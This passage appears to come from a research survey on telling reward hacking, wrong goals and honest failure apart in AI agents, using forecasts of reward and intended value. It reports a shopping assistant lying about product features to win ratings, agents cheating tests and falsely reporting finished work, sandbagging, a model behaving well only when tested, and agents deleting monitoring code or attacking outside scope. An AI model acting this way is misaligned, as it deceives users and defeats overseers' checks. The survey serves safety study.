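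In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they could do only limited harm and developers could still detect most reward hacks and correct the reward. They saw it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. An exception would be when a safety requirement makes even a few hidden failures unacceptable. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can then increase the risk, as in the loan task, where it taught the agent to get past the monitor.

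### Raising the forecast without improving the outcome

MONA removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards, but the agent still gains by making its current action look good. The forecast depends on the supervisor's beliefs, which the agent can often change more easily than the outcome. Picking the highest of many forecasts also leads to overestimates, but here the agent's own words cause the error.

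*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant can see that none of the three models on offer has it. The intended value U is the customer's utility: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and U is 0. If it claims that one television has 8K resolution, the customer may buy it expecting a utility close to 1 and give a high rating, but U is −1. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation reinforces the false claim.

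The researchers define the foresight value as the customer's expected utility over the states of the world that the customer considers possible after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value is the average utility over states from a separate model of the world, which is not given the conversation. What the assistant said still affects the customer's decision, but it doesn't affect the television's features in those states. The model can be wrong about the features, but the assistant's lies can't cause those errors.

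### Feedback before and after the consequences

RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) adds a step before the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The model of the world then works out the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and the customer learns this before giving a rating. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the model of the world. The assistant was a smaller Llama model, trained on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations.

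Liang and colleagues used two training methods. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reward model first learns to predict the customer's preferences, and the assistant then tries new answers and receives the predictions as its reward. With DPO (direct preference optimization), the assistant learns from the collected comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the shopping task results for an assistant based on Llama-2-7B. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

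| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Average utility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | After a result simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| DPO | Before the result | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

When feedback came before the result, ratings rose during training while utility fell. PPO led to significantly lower utility than DPO, possibly because its assistant could keep searching for answers that the reward model overrated. Feedback after the result made the average utility positive with both methods. This held even when the results were simulated by the much smaller model behind the assistant, which supports the argument that a simulation's independence from the conversation matters more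 than its accuracy. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

The researchers then tested two assistants based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 per assistant. Each participant had a requirement for a product, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the assistant out of 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

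| | Trained on feedback before the result | Trained on feedback after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate is how often buyers chose to return the product. Before they knew the result, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so their forecasts did not distinguish the honest assistant from the misleading one. The differences after the result are too large to be chance variation between participants, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared answers.

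A simulation can also end before all the consequences have arrived. If it covers N steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount, the missing part can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The calculation assumes the simulation is correct. Choosing a television takes one decision, but the effects of career advice or a software design could take far more steps to appear.

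### Whether to show the supervisor the outcome

RLHS shows the supervisor outcomes, which MONA leaves out by design. Farquhar and colleagues respond that exaggeration is a one-step hack, while feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step hacks. They would keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with exaggeration by improving supervision in other ways. Neither study compares the two methods on the same task.

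Their results differ partly because the harm was visible in only one of the outcomes. In the shopping task, the customer learned that the television did not have 8K resolution, which exposed the lie. In the loan task, the outcome was a decision that matched biased data, so the hack looked like a success. Showing the supervisor more of the outcome helps if the harm is visible in it. Otherwise, it can lead the supervisor to reward the agent for causing hidden harm.

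The simulations also differed in what the agent could influence. The fixed decision-maker in the loan task read the agent's summary, so the agent could pass information through it. In RLHS, the simulated customer read the conversation but the model of the world did not. An assistant could still persuade the customer to buy a television that has 8K resolution but breaks within a year. The study would not have detected this because it measured utility only by one required feature and the price.

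## Forecast errors and misalignment

A supervisor can expect a good outcome and get a bad one for two different reasons. The supervisor may have misjudged the reward, or the reward may be a poor measure of what the designers wanted. In symbols,

F − U = (F − R) + (R − U)

where F − R is the forecast error and R − U is the amount by which the reward overstates the intended value. The equation holds whatever the agent does, because R cancels out. It only requires all three quantities to be on the same scale.

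The table applies it to five cases with made-up numbers. Each number is an average over many runs of one kind of task.

| Case | F | R | U | F − R | R − U | F − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success as expected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unexpected failure | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward hacking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unforeseen good solution | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
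| Unforeseen reward hacking | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The unforeseen good solution and the unforeseen hack have the same forecast error, −0.6, so a developer who knows only F and R cannot tell whether the agent solved the task or cheated. When the developer expects the reward hacking, the forecast error is zero even though the agent is misaligned, so an accurate reward forecast does not show that the agent is aligned.

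F − U can also mislead unless it is split into its parts. It is only 0.2 for the unforeseen hack, because the supervisor's low forecast happens to be close to the low intended value. By that measure, the supervisor did better on the hack than on the honest failure, where F − U is 0.5.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Some reward hacking is regular enough to forecast. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished the task in 29% of samples. If every attempt to cheat succeeded, Claude's average reward would be 0.45 and the average intended value would be 0. A supervisor who knew the cheating rate could forecast the average reward exactly, and the gap between that forecast and the average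 intended value would equal the average of R − U.

A reward forecast close to 1 can be correct even if the agent does none of the intended work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier research in which hacking alone was enough to reach near-perfect accuracy on some of the main benchmarks.

A total score can also hide the problem when it combines several components. In one experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a language model learned to write biographies for a reward with three components, including detail and correctness. Without a monitor for reward hacking, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 during training and correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, yet the overall score looked high. The model learned to pad its text with exact dates, award years and lists of invented programs, because each counted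 as another checkable claim. A supervisor who forecast only the overall score could have been right throughout, but separate forecasts for each component would have shown that something was wrong.

A large R − U does not prove misalignment either, since patches written in good faith but with bugs that the tests miss can produce the same numbers as expected reward hacking. None of the three quantities measures whether the agent exploited a flaw in the reward.

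### Low reward with intact skills

Low reward is just as ambiguous. Suppose a supervisor forecasts a success rate of 0.8 and the agent succeeds in only three of ten independent runs. If the forecast were right, the probability of three or fewer successes would be less than 0.001, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong. But the agent may have lacked the ability to succeed, or it may have used its abilities for something else, and F, R and U can be identical in both cases.

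The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

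In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is defined. The reward in CoinRun had no such flaw, but during training, running to the right earned exactly as much as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often.

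A success rate may not reveal that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may hit the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) later repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which forecasts the reward during training. Its forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic would therefore forecast a reward at the end of a level even when no coin was there to provide one. The critic and the agent had also learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's forecast peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through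 the wall all 114 times it got there.

The critic's error and the agent's wrong goal both came from the coin's position in training, but one can occur without the other. A supervisor who knew that this agent always runs to the right could have forecast its low reward correctly, but the agent would still have run past the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the effects of a wrong goal and a loss of ability in the same agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the bot past every obstacle, although it could see that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The agent did badly in both tests,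 but it did worse when it skilfully followed the bot, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent is able to do the intended task in the new situation. By "able" they mean that developers could tune the agent to do the task quickly, compared with training a new agent from scratch. They call this definition provisional, but it is useful here because applying it requires evidence beyond the failed run.

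### Forecasting the wrong goal

Later work suggests that developers can partly predict which goal an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Some learned to find only one object, such as a red cross, and others went on to learn a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The tests used 276 pairs of objects, many with colors or shapes that the agent had never seen.

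The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. After giving each object a single score for each agent, Brown and Young could predict in 89.73% of cases which object of a new pair the agent would reach more often. Shape tended to matter more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Although they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried.

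With such a model, a supervisor could correctly forecast that an agent will pursue the wrong goal and earn little reward. The evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with one training run per setting. An agent trained on red crosses also has no obviously correct choice between, for example, a red ring and a black cross. The study therefore shows that the preferences are predictable, but many of them are not clearly wrong.

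Developers can also choose training tasks that expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it helps to favor training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In CoinRun, an agent that only runs to the right would do badly on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so this method would select more of them.

A language-model agent's skill is a poor guide to whether it sticks to the task. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents by planting instructions in their working environment, some relevant to the user's task and some not. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent but did comparatively badly at following only the relevant instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well at this as at the tasks. The most common mistake was to follow both kinds. An agent that does this can still finish the user's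 task and earn the full reward for it, so a forecast of that reward would not reveal the extra actions.

### Intent and competence

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, regardless of how well it does so. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wants. Knowing more about the user would improve its help without making it more aligned.

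By this definition, an aligned coding agent can misread a request, break a program and earn no reward. A misaligned agent can also get high reward, as the CoinRun agent did in the original levels, where it nearly always got the coin while pursuing the end of the level.

Großmann (2026) concludes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. For example, an AI that invented the transformer in 2000 might have done just what its developers wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences would have to call that AI misaligned. Großmann adds that designers have to fix the intended target before they see the outcome, because otherwise they could describe almost any harm as unintended. In the five cases, developers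 should therefore decide how to measure U before the run.

The distinction is hard to apply to real incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The study instructed its classifier to label unclear cases as ordinary errors. It notes that the assumption of error becomes less plausible for some kinds of behavior as models get better at following complex instructions.

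An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps distinguish forecast errors from misalignment. Großmann cites METR's investigation of an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so a misunderstanding of the task's limits cannot explain its behavior. *ConflictBench* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to sort failed attempts to help people. A failure counts as one of alignment if the agent's reasoning contains a plan to only pretend to help, and as one of ability if it contains a sincere plan with a miscalculation. This evidence is reliable only if the written reasoning includes what drove the agent's choice.

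Repeating the task can also provide more information than a single failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two agents each answer a question with eight options correctly in 30% of attempts. When wrong, one always gives the same answer, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly over the seven wrong options. The squared errors summed over the options total 1.4 for both agents. Variance accounts for 30% of this total for the agent that repeats one mistake and 60% for the agent whose mistakes vary.

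On exam questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, although that trend was noisy. The study's leading models were from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Hägele and colleagues interpret consistent errors as systematic pursuit of the wrong objective. This goes too far, because a false belief can cause the same mistake every time. For example, an assistant might always buy apples because it wrongly believes the user wants them. Variance in an agent's behavior doesn't rule out a wrong objective either, since an agent might cheat in only 45% of its attempts.

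### Whether behavior can settle intent

Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise and that it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. The agent's training objective does not settle the question. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but most human motives are about other things. It is also unclear how to distinguish an agent that is wrong about what the user wants from one that wants something else.

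Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this doubt into a proof. They describe an agent by a goal and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the goal into actions, including any mistakes. For any behavior and any goal, some planner connects the two. The CoinRun agent's behavior, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

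- It wants to reach the right-hand end and plans well.
- It wants the coin but plans as if the coin were always at the right-hand end.
- It wants to stay away from the right-hand end but always picks the worst action for that goal.
- It wants nothing and runs to the right regardless.

More observations cannot decide between descriptions of an agent's goal and planner that fit its behavior equally well, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost no complexity, and some absurd descriptions are simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or planners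 that cannot be learned from behavior.

The inference can work with such assumptions. Langosco and colleagues tested it in a small grid world, assuming that any goal would be to reach a particular square. They then calculated whether each run looked more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of reactions. An agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. They note that useful assumptions about goals are generally hard to define in larger environments, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical.

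The proof matters less if a developer only wants to know what the agent will do, because two descriptions that agree in every situation predict the same harm. They may still suggest different results from further training, which developers can test. If the agent learns from a few examples to collect coins wherever they are, it probably already had the necessary skills. Developers can also examine an AI's training history and internals, but inferring a goal from those requires assumptions too.

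In practice, an evaluator sees the agent in only some situations. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if agents can react to signs of being tested, one that always behaves well and one that behaves well only in tests can produce the same test results. To show that a model of the second kind can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama to comply when a prompt made it clear that it was being evaluated. Its behavior was less reliable when the prompt only implied this. Because the model was deliberately trained to act this way, the demonstration doesn't show how common such behavior is. Tests are still useful, because misbehavior in a test shows that the agent doesn't always behave well.

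### Surprise as a warning sign

Since measuring U takes a lot of work, a supervisor might inspect only the runs with a large forecast error, on the reasoning that a forecast mostly reflects the methods the supervisor has thought of. If the reward is much higher than forecast, the agent may have found another method, and nobody has checked whether it is acceptable. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists sudden reward spikes and impossible scores as signs that an agent is tampering with the reward itself. A surprisingly low reward is also worth inspecting, because it may be the first sign that the agent has learned a wrong goal, as in CoinRun.

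A surprisingly high reward is stronger evidence of a hack when honest runs rarely produce one. Suppose that 5% of runs are hacks, and that the reward is surprisingly high in 60% of the hacks and 5% of the honest runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 300 hacks and 475 honest runs would then have surprisingly high rewards. A run with such a reward would have a 39% chance of being a hack, compared with 5% for all runs, and the supervisor could find 60% of the hacks by inspecting about 8% of the runs. The other two rows of the table each change one assumption.

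| Situation | Hacks that surprise | Honest runs that surprise | Chance of a hack after a surprise | Chance of a hack without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks are mostly unfamiliar | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2% |
| The supervisor has learned to forecast hacks | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The agent often finds new honest methods | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% |

A supervisor that has learned to forecast hacks predicts reward more accurately, but its surprise no longer warns of hacking because it expects the hacks. One remedy is to forecast what an honest agent would earn and compare the actual reward with that. If honest work would earn 0.2 and the agent earns 0.8, the difference is large even if the supervisor expected the hack. But the honest reward is hard to estimate when the agent may be more capable than its supervisor.

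An agent that often finds new honest methods causes many false alarms. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, including exploits as well as discoveries such as AlphaGo's move 37. They argue that the same optimization process produces both.

Surprise also fails when the reward depends on a judgment that misses the same errors as the forecast. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI agents doing research are trained to win human approval, the errors that remain are those reviewers are least likely to catch. The supervisor then expects approval, the reviewers give it, and F equals R while U is low. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test for hidden misbehavior and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can infer the test's purpose from the file name, so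 a good result means little, but a reviewer may never think to check the name.

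## Testing whether a wrong forecast points to misalignment

The right response to a surprising run depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* gives the example of a company whose model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it deleted the code to escape monitoring, it would get around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive measures. *Model Incrimination* (2026) argues that an action alone does not show which explanation is correct.

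A forecast may be wrong because the run was unlucky, the supervisor lacked information, the agent could not do the task, or the reward was faulty. An evaluation can test these explanations one at a time.

| Step | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Record forecasts of both the reward and the intended value before the run | Hindsight |
| 2. Repeat the run | Chance |
| 3. Check that the agent can do the task | Lack of ability |
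| 4. Give the supervisor the information it lacked and ask again | The supervisor's ignorance |
| 5. Grade the intended value separately | A faulty reward |
| 6. Include agents whose goals the evaluator knows | A test that gives the same result for every agent |

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but none of the studies discussed here combines all six.

### Recording the forecasts

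Suppose a coding agent is about to upgrade a library in a large project. Before it starts, the supervisor writes down an 80% chance that the hidden tests will pass and a 75% chance that the maintainers would accept the patch. The evaluator also writes down which results would count as a surprise. Recording these in advance guards against hindsight, which can make a failure look suspicious or a hack look predictable.

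A supervisor learns more by forecasting both the agent's reward and the value of its work than by forecasting only one. Suppose the supervisor expects the agent's patches to pass the tests and the maintainers to accept them. If the patches pass but the maintainers keep rejecting them, that points to a flaw in the tests, which the agent may or may not be exploiting. If both results fall short, an ordinary failure is more likely. Even if both forecasts are accurate, the agent could still be misaligned, because the supervisor may have expected reward hacking.

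Researchers can also record in advance how they will interpret the results, which makes selective reporting harder. Before reading any forecasts for OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues set two conditions for concluding that agents cannot tell whether their work will hold up. The forecasts had to be too high, and the agents had to expect less than half of the drop in score where the drop was largest. The agents expected 27% of the drop on tasks where the hidden cases differ by design, but 55% on tasks where the provided cases come with their answers, so the second condition narrowly failed on the latter group.

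### Repeating the run

If the 80% forecast is right, one run in five will fail, but three failures in a row have a probability of only 0.8%.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, checked how many failures persist when agents repeat a task. Their agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. After 124 failed runs, the agents attempted each task twice more, and Canale and Soulis kept the runs where the agent failed at least two of the three attempts. They then restarted each remaining run five times from its first irreversible action and dropped those in which the agent succeeded more than once. This left 62 of the 124 failures, so about half had depended at least partly on chance.

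A persistent failure still does not prove misalignment. Hägele and colleagues divide error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part. They took at least 30 samples for each question or task, and for coding they recorded which tests passed each time. An agent that fails the same test every time has only consistent error.

Such an agent could have any of these problems:

- The test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, so every correct patch fails it. The fault is in the reward.
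- The agent learned an old version of the library and always calls a function that no longer exists. It lacks knowledge.
- The agent deliberately leaves out a feature because it is pursuing another goal.

The supervisor's own errors can also make a forecast wrong. If it overrates every patch of a certain kind, the agent will consistently fall short of the forecast, even when the agent's work is as good as anyone could expect.

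Hägele and colleagues write the consistent error as the sum of two differences, one between the agent's average behavior and the training objective, and one between the training objective and the intended objective. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between the two objectives, and they did not measure the two differences separately. Measuring them separately would help identify a faulty reward, but it would not distinguish a lack of ability from a wrong goal, because both make the agent's behavior differ from the training objective.

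Combining several attempts can show how much of an error is consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same science question. The inconsistent error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent error stayed the same. The inconsistent share of the error rises with the length of a run, even on the same task, so agents that work for a long time probably need more repeats.

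### Checking the agent's ability

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines ability much as Shah and colleagues do. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a few good examples in the prompt or some additional training, makes it do the task well. Suppose the agent succeeds at 30% of library upgrades when simply asked, but at 80% after seeing five good examples. It already had most of the necessary skills, so a lack of ability does not explain the failures.

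Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked. This definition is much broader than Christiano's, because it would include an agent that tried to help but misread a vague request.

The check can mislead in both directions. The examples may have taught the agent to do a task it really couldn't do before. A low score doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability either, because it may be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even when an agent seems to be sandbagging, its motive may be unclear. *Why did my model do that?* investigated apparent sandbagging by two models, R1 and o3, by changing details of the test environment, and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of it. A commenter strongly disagreed about o3 and pointed to more thorough tests in *Stress Testing Deliberative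 Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, some of which varied the consequences of the model's answers.

A loss of ability can also look like misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same training can damage the model's abilities, so some of its bad answers may just be confused. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures capability alongside eight kinds of misbehavior and excludes incoherent answers from the misbehavior rates.

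### Replaying a run with one change

If an agent fails because it missed a fact, it should succeed once it has that fact. Canale and Soulis test this kind of explanation by replaying a failed run with a single change:

1. They restore the simulated shop to its exact state before a chosen step, by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every response is identical.
2. They replace the agent's next action with a different one and let the same agent continue on its own five times.
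3. They return to the same step, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times.
4. They subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the new one.

Replaying the original action matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

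In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most of the models that diagnosed the failure replaced the email. With the best replacements, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the five continuations succeeded after that change, whereas three did with the original refund.

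Canale and Soulis also tested supervisors that watched a run as it happened, without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. The runs were the 62 persistent failures and 25 that had succeeded. Four of the five supervisors also diagnosed the same failures afterward, when they could see the whole run and knew that it had failed. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

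| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain on failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it intervened | Gain on failing runs when diagnosing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 37.1 |
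| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 45.2 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the successful runs alone. Their interventions in successful runs did no harm on average. The supervisors differed mainly in whether their replacement actions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining a failure afterward but had the lowest gain during the run. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later.

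Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so the supervisors might have recognized its style instead of judging the run. Canale and Soulis tested this with extra successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors raised fewer false alarms on the weaker agents' successes (8%) than on the stronger agent's (18%), whereas relying on style would have led them to raise more.

In a test for misalignment, what the new action does matters as much as whether it repairs the run. In 17 of the 33 failures that involved images, the agent had never opened one. If making it open the image leads to success, missing information is enough to explain the failure. Replacing a wrong refund with the right one would repair the run whatever the agent was trying to do, so it reveals much less about the cause. Canale and Soulis also point out that the step where a repair works need not be where the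 failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, changing either step can make the run succeed.

The method needs an environment that an evaluator can restore exactly, which is hard to arrange when an agent sends real emails. Canale and Soulis studied honest mistakes by small models, so it is unclear how an agent with a wrong goal would respond. For example, an agent that cheats only when honest work looks impossible might do the task properly after one helpful change, so a successful repair could hide its willingness to cheat.

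### Giving the supervisor what it lacked

The supervisor may have lacked information too. Suppose it forecast an 80% success rate for the library agent, but the agent succeeds in only 30% of repeated runs. The evaluator finds out that the project relies on an unusual plug-in and tells the supervisor, which lowers its forecast to 35%. The missing information then accounts for 45 of the 50 points between the original forecast and the actual success rate.

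This result is misleading if the evaluator searched for difficulties because the run had failed. Almost any list of difficulties will lower a forecast. The evaluator should therefore prepare the same kind of information for successful runs, without telling the supervisor which runs succeeded, and check that those forecasts stay high.

The missing fact may also be about the agent. If a supervisor learns that the agent deletes failing tests, it can forecast the maintainers' verdict correctly. This explains the supervisor's earlier error but doesn't show that the agent is aligned, because deleting failing tests is itself a sign of misalignment.

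More information does not help a forecaster if it omits the relevant facts. In OWE-Bench, agents that knew their score on the provided cases still overestimated their score on the hidden ones by 18.5 points. Repeating step 4 with ever more detail about the provided cases would seem to rule out ignorance as the explanation, even though the supervisor still did not know how the hidden cases differed.

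### Sandwiching

Sandwiching can measure a supervisor's error even if the evaluator doesn't know what the supervisor is missing. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. The ordinary person supervises the model without the expert's help, and the expert grades the result at the end. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Cotra proposed the technique in 2021, and Irving and Askell had a similar idea in 2019.

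Suppose an ordinary supervisor forecasts a value of 0.8 for the library patches, an expert who sees the same material forecasts 0.5, and the average value turns out to be 0.45. The supervisor's error of 0.35 then has two parts:

0.8 − 0.45 = (0.8 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.45)

The supervisor's lack of expertise accounts for 0.30 of the error, and the expert's forecast was off by only 0.05. If the expert had also forecast 0.8, lack of expertise would not explain the error, and there would be more reason to examine the agent.

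Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. People used an unreliable language model to help them answer specialized exam questions or questions about stories they did not have time to read. Known answers replaced the expert. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did on their own, but they still made mistakes. The researchers excluded one participant from each task who did better than the model, because the method requires a supervisor who lacks something the model has.

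Sandwiching can also measure how the supervisor's errors affect training. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap in alignment between non-expert and expert supervision. A grading error may matter little if it doesn't change what the model learns.

The supervisor's error can grow while the agent learns from the supervisor. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for research experiments. Another copy of Haiku graded the plans, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. In a second setting, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote and graded short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. When the agents trained on the weaker grader's scores, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell, typically within a few hundred training steps.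 At their best, the agents achieved 39% of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores for the research plans, and 8% for the stories.

The weaker grader's scores also agreed less with the expert's as training went on. An estimate of the grader's error made before training can therefore be much too low afterward, so an evaluator should measure the error again on the current agent's work. Otherwise, the evaluator might attribute the extra error to the agent's ability or to chance, when the agent has learned to write what the grader overrates.

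The expert's grades can also be noisy. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, so a small difference based on a single grading is weak evidence. An expert may also share the supervisor's blind spots, especially if both are models from the same company. Both would then make the same wrong forecast, which would make the agent look more suspicious than it is. If both missed the same hidden flaw when grading the finished work, the agent would look less suspicious than it is.

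### Grading the intended value and looking for exploits

Step 5 requires a judgment of the intended value that does not depend on the reward. For the library upgrade, maintainers could review the patches, as in METR's study. They should not know which patches passed the tests. If they reject patches that passed, the evaluator must then determine whether the agent exploited a gap in the tests on purpose. The reviews can mislead the evaluator if reviewers miss a well-hidden flaw or reject good work because its style is unfamiliar.

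One way to look for exploitation is to audit the transcripts, as Cole and colleagues did for all 2,912 runs in OWE-Bench. Language models read every run, and the researchers checked by hand every finding they counted. A run counted as an exploit attempt only if the commands themselves showed the agent pursuing the score without doing the intended work. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to guess the random numbers that had generated the hidden answers. Failed and reversed attempts also counted.

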